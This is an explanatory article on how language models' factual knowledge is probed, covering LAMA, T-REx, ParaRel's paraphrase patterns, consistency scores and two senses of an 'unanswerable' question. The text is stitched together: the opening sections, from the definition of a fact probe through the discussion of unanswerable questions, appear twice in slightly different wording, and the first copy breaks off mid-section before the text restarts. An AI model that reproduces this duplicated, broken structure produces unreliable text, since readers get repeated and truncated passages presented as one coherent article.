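# ParaRel and Related Tests of What Language Models Know and When They Should Abstain

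## What is a relation-based fact probe, and what makes a question unanswerable?

A relation-based fact probe tests which facts a language model can supply from memory. The facts come from a database that stores each one as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Homeland, originally aired on, Showtime). For each relation, the tester writes a sentence template, or pattern, fills in the subject, leaves the object blank and checks whether the model completes the sentence with the object in the database. Because the same pattern works for every triple with that relation, a few dozen patterns yield tens of thousands of questions with known answers.

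ParaRel is a relation-based fact probe. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) to check whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Since 2023, other researchers have used it to test whether a model can decline questions it would get wrong. Both uses build on an earlier probe, LAMA, and on how language models acquire facts.

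### Pretraining and parametric knowledge

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are whole words or fragments of rarer words. In pretraining, developers hide parts of a very large body of text from the network and adjust the network's numerical weights, called parameters, so that it predicts the hidden tokens better. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the hidden tokens are the right answers.

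Models differ in what they see while they predict. A left-to-right model sees only the tokens that come before the one it must predict, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these successive predictions:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Left-to-right models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, predict each token from the ones before it. A masked model uses the text on both sides of a gap. The best-known masked model is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained at Google on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a mask symbol and trained the network to restore the originals. For each gap, BERT computes a score for every one of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Because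 BERT was trained to fill in blanks, masked models were a natural choice for the early fact probes. A left-to-right model can fill in the same blanks, but it can't use the words that follow them.

To fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", a model must have retained something from its training text, because grammar alone is not enough. Parametric knowledge is what a model can supply from its trained weights, without documents or search. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared answering this way to taking a closed-book exam. They took T5, a Google model that reads a question and writes out an answer, and trained it further on questions with no supporting text. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the version with 220 million parameters scored 23.8% and the version with 11 billion scored 42.3%. More pretraining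 on Wikipedia sentences with the names and dates masked raised the largest model's score to 51.0%.

The small models in *NanoKnow* (2026) show the same upward trend with size. When the researchers gave each model a passage from its own pretraining data that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply for all of them, though the relative gain was smaller for larger models. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact that was in its training text. Roberts and colleagues had already noted that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

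### From a database entry to a scored answer

For example, Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, holds the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan). The code for the country is Q228, the code for the relation is P37, and the code for the language is Q7026.

In *T-REx*, Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues matched Wikidata triples with Wikipedia abstracts, the opening passages of articles, and obtained 11 million matched triples from 3.09 million abstracts. Their software first marks the names in a passage and links them to Wikidata entries, then looks in three ways for triples whose parts occur there. The strictest requires the subject, relation and object to appear in the same sentence. A looser one accepts any sentence with both the subject and object. The third assumes that every sentence of an abstract is about the article's subject, so only the object has to appear.

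The Andorra triple, printed as a full record on the project page for *T-REx* (2018), came from the third method and shows how rough its matches can be. The software matched "Catalan" in the opening sentence, where a parenthesis gives the country's name in Catalan, but the sentence that states the official language comes later in the passage. Elsahar and colleagues asked crowd workers to check 2,600 matches and to accept a triple only if the document explicitly stated it. The third method reached 97.8% accuracy, the strictest 95.7% and the loosest 88%. The Andorra record would pass this check because the fact could be stated anywhere in the document. This is good enough for a fact probe, since BERT was trained on Wikipedia and the match gives reasonable assurance that the fact appeared somewhere in its training text.

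LAMA turns the triple into a question using a pattern for the relation, "The official language of [X] is [Y]". Filling in the subject and leaving the object blank gives the cloze prompt "The official language of Andorra is ___". The answer counts as correct if the model ranks "Catalan" above every other token.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists the answers that BERT-large, the bigger of the two BERT models, gave for the same pattern with Mauritius as the subject. English came first with a log probability of −0.6 and French second with −0.9, or about 55% and 41% if the logarithms are natural. The answer in the database was English, so the model scored a point. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who came from Florence, Rome and Florence tied at −1.8, about 17% each. Rome was listed first, and a correct answer listed second scores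 no point.

### LAMA, the first widely used probe

Petroni and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and University College London, called their probe LAMA, for "LAnguage Model Analysis". It came with a definition: a pretrained model knows a fact if it can predict the masked object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. They drew the facts from four sources:

- T-REx, from which they took 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each;
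- Google-RE, a hand-made collection of facts from Wikipedia, from which they took place of birth, date of birth and place of death;
- ConceptNet, a store of common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly", with 16 relations;
- SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, from which they rewrote 305 questions as statements with a blank.

The LAMA team wrote one pattern by hand for each T-REx and Google-RE relation. They knew that some wordings of a relation worked better than others for a given model, but argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. Later scores fit that reading. In *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021) list 31.1% for the smaller BERT with the original patterns and 43.3% with automatically optimized prompts. They reached 48.4% by training BERT further on other triples of the same relations, though some of that gain may come from the extra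 training rather than from facts BERT already held.

Petroni and colleagues also required each answer to be a single token, because longer answers need a search procedure whose settings could affect the measurement. This rule excludes many ordinary facts, such as that the capital of Andorra is Andorra la Vella. To compare the models fairly, they had every model rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens, which were the ones that all the models' vocabularies shared.

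The score is precision at 1. A fact scores 1 if the correct object ranks first and 0 otherwise, and the result for a source is the mean over its relations. Precision at 10 counts a fact as correct if the object ranks in the first ten. For relations with several correct objects, the team removed the other objects listed as valid in the data from the ranking, so that a model would not lose a point for naming a different true answer.

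The team added baselines because a percentage is hard to interpret on its own. One baseline always named the objects that occurred most often for the relation in the test data, so it needed no knowledge of the subject. Two others used a trained relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and extracts triples from them, and ran it on the sentences that state the test facts. The plain version had to identify the subject by matching its name. The "oracle" version was given the identity of the subject and object, and could get credit even if it had picked the wrong subject. For the SQuAD questions, the baseline was DrQA, a system that searches documents for answers.

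The T-REx results differ a good deal by type of relation. In a 1-1 relation, such as "capital of", each subject has one object and each object has one subject. In an N-1 relation, such as "born in", each subject has one object, but many subjects can share that object. In an N-M relation, such as "shares a border with", a subject can have several objects.

| Relation type | Relations | Facts | Most frequent object | Extractor, plain | Extractor, oracle | BERT-base | BERT-large |
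|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| N-1 | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| N-M | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

BERT-large far outperformed every baseline on 1-1 relations, though there are only two such relations. It matched the oracle extractor on N-1 relations but fell well behind it on N-M relations, where it scored barely two points above the frequency baseline, which predicts the most common object. Over all 41 relations, that baseline reaches about two thirds of BERT-large's score without using the subject. The other four language models scored far below BERT. The best, Transformer-XL, reached 18.3% overall, below the frequency baseline.

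BERT-large scored 10.5% on Google-RE, against 7.6% for the oracle extractor, and 19.2% on ConceptNet. On the SQuAD questions it scored 17.4% against 37.5% for DrQA, but the gap narrowed to 57.1% against 63.5% when the right answer only had to be among the top ten (precision at 10). On T-REx, the right answer was among BERT's top ten in about 60% of cases.

Petroni and colleagues judged BERT-large's recall "remarkably competitive with non-neural and supervised alternatives", and suggested that models trained on ever more text might one day replace knowledge bases that software extracts from text. This claim is more modest than their paper's title may suggest. They compared BERT-large with an off-the-shelf extractor, not a curated database like Wikidata, and the model returned the wrong object two times in three, too often to replace such a database. They also warned that BERT might have succeeded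 only by learning which names tend to occur together.

LAMA is still in use. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains models on anonymized text so that they learn language without learning facts, and uses LAMA to check whether this worked. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7%, while its counterpart trained on anonymized text scored 3.9%. The drop is decent evidence that LAMA scores depend on the facts in the training text and not only on general language skill. ParaRel reuses 38 of LAMA's 41 T-REx relations and gives each of them several patterns instead of one.

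### Two meanings of "unanswerable"

BERT-large gets roughly two thirds of the T-REx facts in LAMA wrong, although Wikidata has an answer to every one of those questions. Whether they count as "unanswerable" depends on whether the word means that no answer exists or that the model doesn't know it.

The recorded answer to "Which company develops the JDK?" (a toolkit for Java programmers) is Oracle. BERT-large's top five predictions were IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia. The question is answerable, and many people could answer it, but this model could not, at least in this wording. Another model might. "In which year did Andorra join the European Union?" is unanswerable because Andorra is not a member, so no year is correct, however good the model or its reference material.

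*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls the first kind "model-specific unknown knowledge" and the second "model-agnostic unknown knowledge". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, makes the same distinction between limits of the model's knowledge and defects of the query. Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Roberts and colleagues inspected 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong and labeled 17 of the questions "unanswerable" because the answer depended on a date or source that the question left out. For example, anyone who knew the intended date could have answered the question about who was secretary of state for Northern Ireland.

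*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the first meaning a formal definition.

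## What is a relation-based fact probe, and what makes a question unanswerable?

A relation-based fact probe tests which facts a language model can supply from memory. The facts come from a database of triples, each of which links a subject to an object through a relation, as in (Homeland, originally aired on, Showtime). The tester writes a sentence template, or pattern, for each relation, fills in the subject, leaves the object blank and checks whether the model completes the sentence with the object in the database. Because one pattern works for every triple with the same relation, a few dozen patterns yield tens of thousands of questions with known answers.

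ParaRel is a relation-based fact probe. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) to check whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Since 2023, other researchers have used it to test whether a model can decline questions that it would get wrong. Both uses build on an earlier probe, LAMA, and on how language models acquire facts.

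### Pretraining and parametric knowledge

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are whole words or fragments of rarer words. In pretraining, developers hide parts of a very large body of text from the network and adjust its numerical weights, called parameters, so that it predicts the hidden tokens better. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the hidden tokens are the right answers.

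Models differ in what they see while they predict. A left-to-right model sees only the tokens that come before the one it must predict, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these successive predictions:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

OpenAI's GPT models are left-to-right models, which predict each token from the text before it. A masked model uses the text on both sides of a gap. The best-known masked model is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained at Google on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a mask symbol and trained the network to restore the originals. For each gap, BERT computes a score for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Because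 this training is already a fill-in-the-blank test, masked models were a natural choice for the early fact probes. Left-to-right models can be tested the same way, but they can't use the words after the blank.

A language model can't fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265" from grammar alone, so it must have retained something from its training text. Parametric knowledge is what a model can supply from its trained weights, without documents or search. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared answering from this knowledge to taking a closed-book exam. They gave T5, a Google model that reads a question and writes an answer, further training on questions with no supporting text. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the version with 220 million parameters scored 23.8% and the version with 11 billion scored 42.3%.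 More pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with the names and dates masked raised the largest model's score to 51.0%.

The small models in *NanoKnow* (2026) show the same upward trend with size. When the researchers gave each model a passage from its own pretraining data that contained the answer, accuracy jumped for all of them, though the relative gain was smaller for larger models. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact at test time even though the fact was in its training text. Roberts and colleagues had already noted that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

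### From a database entry to a scored answer

For example, Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan). The triple's codes are Q228 for the country, P37 for the relation, and Q7026 for the language.

Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, in *T-REx*, matched Wikidata triples with Wikipedia abstracts, the opening passages of articles, and obtained 11 million matched triples from 3.09 million abstracts. Their software marks the names in a passage, links them to Wikidata entries and then looks for triples whose parts occur there. Pronouns make this harder, because the subject of an article is often named once and then called "he" or "it". One version of the software therefore assumes that every sentence of an abstract is about the article's subject and looks only for the object.

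The Andorra triple, which the project page for *T-REx* (2018) prints as a full record, came from that version and shows how rough such a match can be. The software found "Catalan" in the opening sentence, inside a parenthesis that gives the country's name in Catalan, but the sentence that states the official language comes later in the passage. Elsahar and colleagues had crowd workers check 2,600 matches and accept a triple only if the document explicitly stated it. The version that looks only for the object reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 88% for a version that accepts any sentence containing both subject and object. The Andorra record would pass this check because the fact could be anywhere in the document, not just in the matched sentence. This is good enough for a fact probe, since BERT was trained on Wikipedia and the match gives reasonable assurance that the fact appeared somewhere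 in its training text.

LAMA turns the triple into a question using a pattern, which for this relation is "The official language of [X] is [Y]". Filling in the subject and leaving the object blank gives the cloze prompt "The official language of Andorra is ___". The answer counts as correct if the model ranks "Catalan" above every other token.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists the answers that BERT-large, the bigger of the two BERT models, gave for the same pattern with Mauritius as the subject. English came first with a log probability of −0.6 and French second with −0.9, or about 55% and 41% if the logarithms are natural. The database also had English, so the answer counted as correct. The model missed the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, which was Florence. Rome and Florence both had a log probability of −1.8, about 17% each,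 but Rome was listed first, and the scoring gives no credit for a correct answer in second place.

### LAMA, the first widely used probe

Petroni and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and University College London, called their probe LAMA, for "LAnguage Model Analysis". It came with a definition: a pretrained model knows a fact if it can predict the masked object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. They drew the facts from four sources:

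- T-REx, from which they took 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each;
- Google-RE, a hand-made collection of facts from Wikipedia, from which they took place of birth, date of birth and place of death;
- ConceptNet, a store of common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly", with 16 relations;
- SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, from which they rewrote 305 questions as statements with a blank.

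The LAMA team wrote one pattern by hand for each T-REx and Google-RE relation. They knew that some wordings would work better than others for a given model, but argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. Later scores fit that reading. Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021), in *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, list 31.1% for the smaller BERT with the original patterns and 43.3% with software-optimized prompts. They reached 48.4% by training BERT further on triples of the same relations, though some of this last gain may come from the extra training rather than from facts BERT already held.

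The answer also had to be a single token. Longer answers need a search procedure with its own settings, and Petroni and colleagues did not want those settings to affect the results. This rule excludes many ordinary facts, such as that Andorra's capital is Andorra la Vella. To compare the models fairly, the team also had them all rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens, which were the ones their vocabularies shared.

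The score is precision at 1. A fact scores 1 if the right object ranks first and 0 otherwise, and the result for a source is the mean over its relations. Precision at 10 works the same way but counts the right object anywhere in the first ten places. For relations that allow several correct objects, the team removed from the ranking the other objects that the data listed as valid, so that a model would not lose a point for naming a different true answer.

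The team added baselines because a percentage alone would mean little. One baseline always names the objects that occur most often for the relation in the test data, so it needs no knowledge of the subject. Another is a relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and pulls triples out of them, which was given the sentences that state the test facts. In its plain form, it had to recognize the subject by matching the name. In its "oracle" form, it was given the identity of the subject and object, and could be marked correct even if it had picked the wrong subject. For the SQuAD questions, the baseline was DrQA, a system that searches documents for answers.

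The T-REx results differ a lot by relation type. In a 1-1 relation, such as "capital of", each subject has one object and each object has one subject. In an N-1 relation, such as "born in", each subject has one object, but many subjects can share it. In an N-M relation, such as "shares a border with", a subject can have several objects.

| Relation type | Relations | Facts | Most frequent object | Extractor, plain | Extractor, oracle | BERT-base | BERT-large |
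|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| N-1 | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| N-M | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

BERT-large scored far higher than every baseline on 1-1 relations, though only two relations are of this type. It matched the oracle extractor on N-1 relations but fell well behind it on N-M relations, where it scored barely two points above the frequency baseline. That baseline ignores the subject and always names the relation's most common object, yet over all 41 relations it reaches about two thirds of BERT-large's score. The other four language models in the study scored well below BERT, and the best of them, Transformer-XL, reached 18.3% overall, which is below the frequency baseline.

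On the other sources, BERT-large scored 19.2% for ConceptNet and 10.5% for Google-RE, where the oracle extractor scored 7.6%. On the SQuAD questions it scored 17.4% against 37.5% for DrQA, but the gap narrowed to 57.1% against 63.5% when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counted (precision at 10). On T-REx, the right answer was among BERT's first ten choices in around 60% of cases.

Petroni and colleagues judged BERT-large's recall "remarkably competitive with non-neural and supervised alternatives", and suggested that models trained on ever larger bodies of text might one day replace knowledge bases that software extracts from text. They compared BERT-large with an off-the-shelf extractor, not with a curated database like Wikidata. BERT-large would be a poor replacement for a curated database, since it returned the wrong object two times in three. They also warned that BERT might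 have answered correctly only because it had learned which names tend to occur together.

Researchers still use LAMA. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains models on anonymized text so that they learn language without facts, and uses LAMA to check whether this worked. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7%, while its counterpart trained on anonymized text scored 3.9%. The drop is decent evidence that LAMA scores depend on the facts in the training text and not only on general language skill. ParaRel uses 38 of LAMA's 41 T-REx relations and gives each one several patterns instead of one.

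### Two meanings of "unanswerable"

BERT-large failed on roughly two thirds of the T-REx facts, although every one of those questions has an answer in Wikidata. Whether they count as "unanswerable" depends on whether the word means that a question has no answer or that the model can't answer it.

The recorded answer to "Which company develops the JDK?" is Oracle (the JDK is a toolkit for Java programmers). BERT-large's first five choices were IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia. Many people could answer this question, and another model might, but BERT-large could not, at least in LAMA's wording. The question "In which year did Andorra join the European Union?" is different because Andorra is not a member. No year is correct, so a better model or library would not help.

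The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the JDK fact "model-specific unknown knowledge" and uses "model-agnostic unknown knowledge" for questions that nobody can answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), likewise separates defects of the query from limits of the model's knowledge. Usage varies, however. When Roberts and colleagues inspected 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, they labeled 17 of the questions "unanswerable" because the answer depended on a date or source that the question left out. One of these questions, about who the secretary of state for Northern Ireland was, would have been answerable if it had included the intended date.

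For facts that a particular model lacks, *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) offers a formal definition. Take a fact, all the questions q that ask for it, their right answers a, and a threshold ε that is above 0.5 and at most 1. The fact is unanswerable for the model if

P(a | q) < ε for every q and a.

The definition counts a fact as known if any one wording works, so it is more generous than LAMA, which tries only one. It is also stricter, because the answer's probability must pass a threshold. BERT-large correctly ranked Apple first as the maker of the iPod Touch, but with a log probability of −1.6, about 20%. That counts as knowledge under LAMA but falls below the threshold. Because nobody can try every possible wording, a verdict that a model doesn't know a fact is always provisional.

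A ParaRel question can be unanswerable only because a particular model lacks the fact. Each question starts from a triple with a recorded object, so a correct answer always exists, and a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another. ParaRel has no questions with false premises, such as Andorra's accession, so researchers who want to know how models treat those need other datasets.

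### Why a model that cannot abstain must guess

Wen and colleagues define abstention as the refusal to answer a query. BERT cannot refuse in a test like LAMA, because softmax spreads all the probability over the vocabulary and the tester takes the most probable token as the answer, however low its probability. For "The native language of Mammootty is ___", BERT-large's first choice was Malayalam, which is correct, with a log probability of −0.2, or about 82%. For "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", its first choice was Hess, with a log probability of −7.0, or less than 0.1%.

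Wrong answers of this sort usually look plausible. Petroni and colleagues found that even when BERT-large produced the wrong object, it was generally of the right type, such as a company for a product's maker or a profession for a person's occupation. A reader who did not know the fact could not tell that the answer was wrong.

Models that write free text, such as the T5 models of Roberts and colleagues, could in principle answer "I don't know". But training rewarded the T5 models for the literal text of an answer, and the team reported that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". The usual scoring also favors guessing. Under precision at 1, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, and an abstention scores 0, so guessing never does worse on average than abstaining, however small p is. Developers who choose between models by such a score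 will favor the one that always answers.

Petroni and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the log probability of BERT-large's first choice and whether that choice was correct. A tester could therefore set a confidence threshold and treat any answer below it as an abstention, a method Wen and colleagues describe as typical. LAMA had no such threshold, and its scores do not distinguish facts the model recalled from lucky guesses.

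## How was ParaRel built, and what does it measure?

ParaRel supplies prompts that ask for the same fact in different words, which is one way to separate recall from lucky guessing. If BERT completes "Homeland originally aired on ___" with Showtime but "Homeland premiered on ___" with another channel, at least one answer is wrong, and the correct one may depend more on the prompt's wording than on a stored fact.

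Elazar and colleagues also had a practical reason for building ParaRel. Language models are attractive as knowledge bases partly because people can query them in ordinary language. But people word the same question differently, and a usable knowledge base has to give them all the same answer. Pretraining does nothing to ensure this. For example, Wikipedia and Reddit may contradict each other in very different styles, and a model can predict both texts well by pairing each style with its own version of the facts.

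### Building the patterns

ParaRel takes its facts from T-REx, as LAMA does, and adds new patterns. Elazar and colleagues began with LAMA's single pattern for each relation, which they called the base pattern and treated as the relation's definition.

Next the team went through LPAQA, an earlier collection of software-generated prompts. The software either translated patterns into another language and back, or extracted them from sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a fact. Both methods introduced errors. For example, a sentence that names a person and a city may be about where she worked, not where she was born. The team kept only the LPAQA patterns that were paraphrases of the base pattern.

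They then used a search engine called SPIKE to look for wordings that people actually use. Shlain, Taub-Tabib and colleagues designed it to search Wikipedia by grammatical structure (*Syntactic Search by Example*, 2020). A user types an example sentence, such as "Paul was a founder of Microsoft", and marks the words that matter. SPIKE finds the grammatical links between the marked words and returns sentences with the same links, with any person in place of Paul and any organization in place of Microsoft. The ParaRel team used it to find Wikipedia sentences containing a subject and object from T-REx, then extracted patterns from those sentences by hand.

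Finally, they added paraphrases from their own knowledge of English. Two more team members reviewed every pattern, corrected those that needed it, and discarded any they could not agree on.

ParaRel has 328 patterns for 38 relations. Each relation has between 2 and 20 patterns, with an average of 8.63. Within a relation, the patterns have on average 4.74 different syntactic structures and 6.03 different wordings. The team dropped three of LAMA's 41 relations because they were poorly defined or mixed several kinds of entity. They also removed some of the data to fit the patterns. For example, most entries for the "genre" relation are about music, so they removed objects such as "sitcom" and "thriller".

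Most of ParaRel's paraphrases differ only mildly, so a model that fails the test fails under fairly small changes. Elazar and colleagues classified 100 pairs of paraphrases by type, and a pair could fall under several types. Synonyms were the most common, with 41 cases, as in "[X] died in [Y]" and "[X] expired at [Y]". There were 16 changes to function words, as in "[X] is [Y] citizen" and "[X], who is a citizen of [Y]", and 11 additions that do not affect the meaning, such as "border" and "common border". Tense changed in 10 cases, and 7 switched between active and passive. *UniArk* (2024) found that the patterns in ParaTrex, a later collection, overlap less in wording and vary more in syntax than ParaRel's.

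### Do people accept the paraphrases?

This kind of test works only if the patterns mean the same thing, because a model can correctly give different answers to different questions. Elazar and colleagues used the term "quasi-paraphrase" because they did not require strict logical equivalence. To check the patterns, they sampled up to five per relation and paired each with the base pattern. They filled both with the same subject and object, then asked five graduate students in language processing whether the two sentences were paraphrases. For control pairs, they used patterns from different relations, again filled with the same names, so the students had to judge by the patterns alone.

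The students' answers matched the team's labels for 95.5% of the 156 candidate paraphrases and 98.3% of the 61 controls, or about seven disagreements and one. These figures are somewhat flattering. Only one student judged each pair, so they measure agreement with the team, not agreement between independent readers. When an answer differed from the team's label, the team asked the student, without saying why, to label the pair again, to allow for random slips. The sample also covers a little over half of the 290 patterns the team added to LAMA's. However, the team inspected the remaining disagreements and fixed further problems, so the released patterns should be slightly better than the ones the students saw.

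### Candidate sets and the 31 relations that count

The test works like LAMA's, but with every pattern for the relation instead of one. LAMA let a model choose from about 21,000 tokens, whereas ParaRel restricts the answer to a candidate set, which contains only the objects that occur in the data for that relation. For "born in", these are places such as Paris, London and Tokyo. The answer is the candidate with the highest probability:

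answer = argmax P(o | prompt), for o in the candidate set

Without this restriction, BERT might complete a sentence about where a program "originally aired" with "tv", which is reasonable but does not name a channel. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that candidate sets make the task easier, and argued that poor consistency with them implies even worse consistency without them.

How much easier depends on how many candidates the relation has. A model that guesses at random among k candidates will give the same answer to two prompts with probability 1/k. With a hundred candidates, its answers would agree only 1% of the time, but the relation that places things on continents has just five, so they would agree 20% of the time. ParaRel scores are therefore hard to compare across relations without knowing how many candidates each has.

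Following LAMA, Elazar and colleagues kept only triples whose answer is a single token for every model in the study, which left 26,813. They measured consistency on the 31 N-1 relations. They treated the other 7 of the 38 relations, which are N-M, separately because two different answers to an N-M prompt can both be right. For example, a model might name Albania as a neighbor of Greece when given one wording and Bulgaria when given another. The team calculated the same pairwise score for N-M relations but called it determinism, since a knowledge base should at least return its results in a fixed order. BERT-large scored 52.9% on determinism.

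The boundary between the two groups is not clean. LAMA had only 25 relations with one object per subject, so at least six relations that LAMA classed as N-M count as N-1 in ParaRel. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), Hagström, Saynova and colleagues found that the data sometimes lists two objects for one subject. For example, the SNES-CD, a game console, is listed once as a product of Sony and once as a product of Nintendo. In the official-language relation, 280 of the 900 entries were duplicates of this kind, as one would expect for countries with more than one official language. The researchers removed that relation from their version of the dataset.

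### How the scores work

The main score, Consistency, compares a model's answers two at a time. A relation with n patterns gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each triple, and the score for the triple is the share of those pairs in which the two answers match:

Consistency = matching pairs ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose that a relation has four patterns and the model's answers for one subject are A, A, B and B. Four patterns give six pairs. Only two of those pairs match, the two A's and the two B's, so the score is 2/6, or 33%. If the answers were A, A, A and B, three pairs would match, so a single differing answer would lower the score from 100% to 50%. With only two patterns, the score for a triple is always 0 or 100%.

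The score for a relation is the mean over its triples, and the overall score is the mean over the relations, so a relation with few triples counts as much as one with many. Elazar and colleagues noted that pooling the triples gives similar results.

Whether the answers are right makes no difference to Consistency, so the team reported several other scores alongside it:

- Accuracy is the share of triples for which the model picks the right object with LAMA's base pattern.
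- Consistent-Acc is the share for which it picks the right object with every pattern.
- Succ-Objs is the share for which it picks the right object with at least one pattern.
- Know-Const is Consistency measured only on the triples that count toward Succ-Objs.
- Unk-Const is Consistency measured on the remaining triples, for which no pattern worked.

In the example with answers A, A, B and B, suppose the first pattern is LAMA's. If A is the right object, the triple counts as a success for Accuracy and Succ-Objs but a failure for Consistent-Acc, and its 33% goes into Know-Const. If B is the right object, the only difference is that the triple fails on Accuracy, because LAMA's pattern happens to be one of the two that led to A. If C is the right object, the triple fails on all three measures of correctness, and its 33% goes into Unk-Const.

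Succ-Objs is a generous measure of what a model knows. One successful wording is enough, as in the formal definition from *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary*, but Succ-Objs does not require the answer to pass a probability threshold. A relation with 20 patterns gives the model up to 20 chances to guess the right object, and a small candidate set makes each guess more likely to be right.

The consistency measure, in contrast, can be too strict. Elazar and colleagues defined a consistent model as one whose answers do not contradict each other, and wrote that a city and its country do not contradict each other as birthplaces. But in their slides for a conference talk, the test is whether two predictions are equal. The candidates for "born in" include both Glasgow and Scotland, as Hagström and colleagues pointed out, so a model that gives one and then the other fails the test without contradicting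 itself.

### Results for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT

Elazar and colleagues tested three families of masked models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa is Facebook's version of BERT, trained longer on much more text, and ALBERT is a Google variant that reuses the same parameters across its layers. "BERT-large-wwm" is a version of BERT-large trained by masking whole words instead of fragments. The majority baseline works like LAMA's frequency baseline. All figures are percentages, averaged over relations.

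| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent-Acc | Succ-Objs | Know-Const | Unk-Const |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 46.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 48.1 |
| BERT-large-wwm | 48.7 | 60.9 | 29.3 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 | 56.2 | 56.3 | 43.9 |
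| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 46.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 16.7 | 45.8 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 40.5 |

BERT-large picked the right object for 48.1% of facts with LAMA's pattern. This is higher than the 32.3% it scored on LAMA's T-REx facts, mainly because of the candidate sets and the narrower choice of triples. It was right with at least one pattern for 65.7% of facts, but with every pattern for only 29.5%. For the other 36% or so, it was right with some patterns and wrong with others. A single-pattern probe such as LAMA counts each of these facts as known or unknown without showing that a different wording would change the result.

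Consistency alone is not enough to judge a model by, since the majority baseline scores 100% by giving the same answer whatever the prompt. On Consistent-Acc, the strictest measure, the baseline scores 23.1%, which is higher than both RoBERTa models and ALBERT-base and less than a point below ALBERT-xxlarge. Four of the seven models therefore did about as well as a rule that doesn't use the subject, or worse. Even BERT-large was only six points ahead of the baseline.

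Models also answered more consistently about facts they could retrieve with at least one pattern. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on these facts (Know-Const) and 48.1% on facts it never got right (Unk-Const). The gap supports using agreement across paraphrases as a sign of knowledge, but a weak one, because two paraphrases still led to the same wrong answer nearly half the time on the facts BERT-large never got right. Some of this agreement probably occurs because the model, like the majority baseline, gives a common object for the relation regardless of the subject.

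A few of BERT-large's predictions, each for three patterns of the same relation, show how the failures look.

| Subject | Recorded object | Answers to three patterns | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adriaan Pauw (birthplace) | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 |
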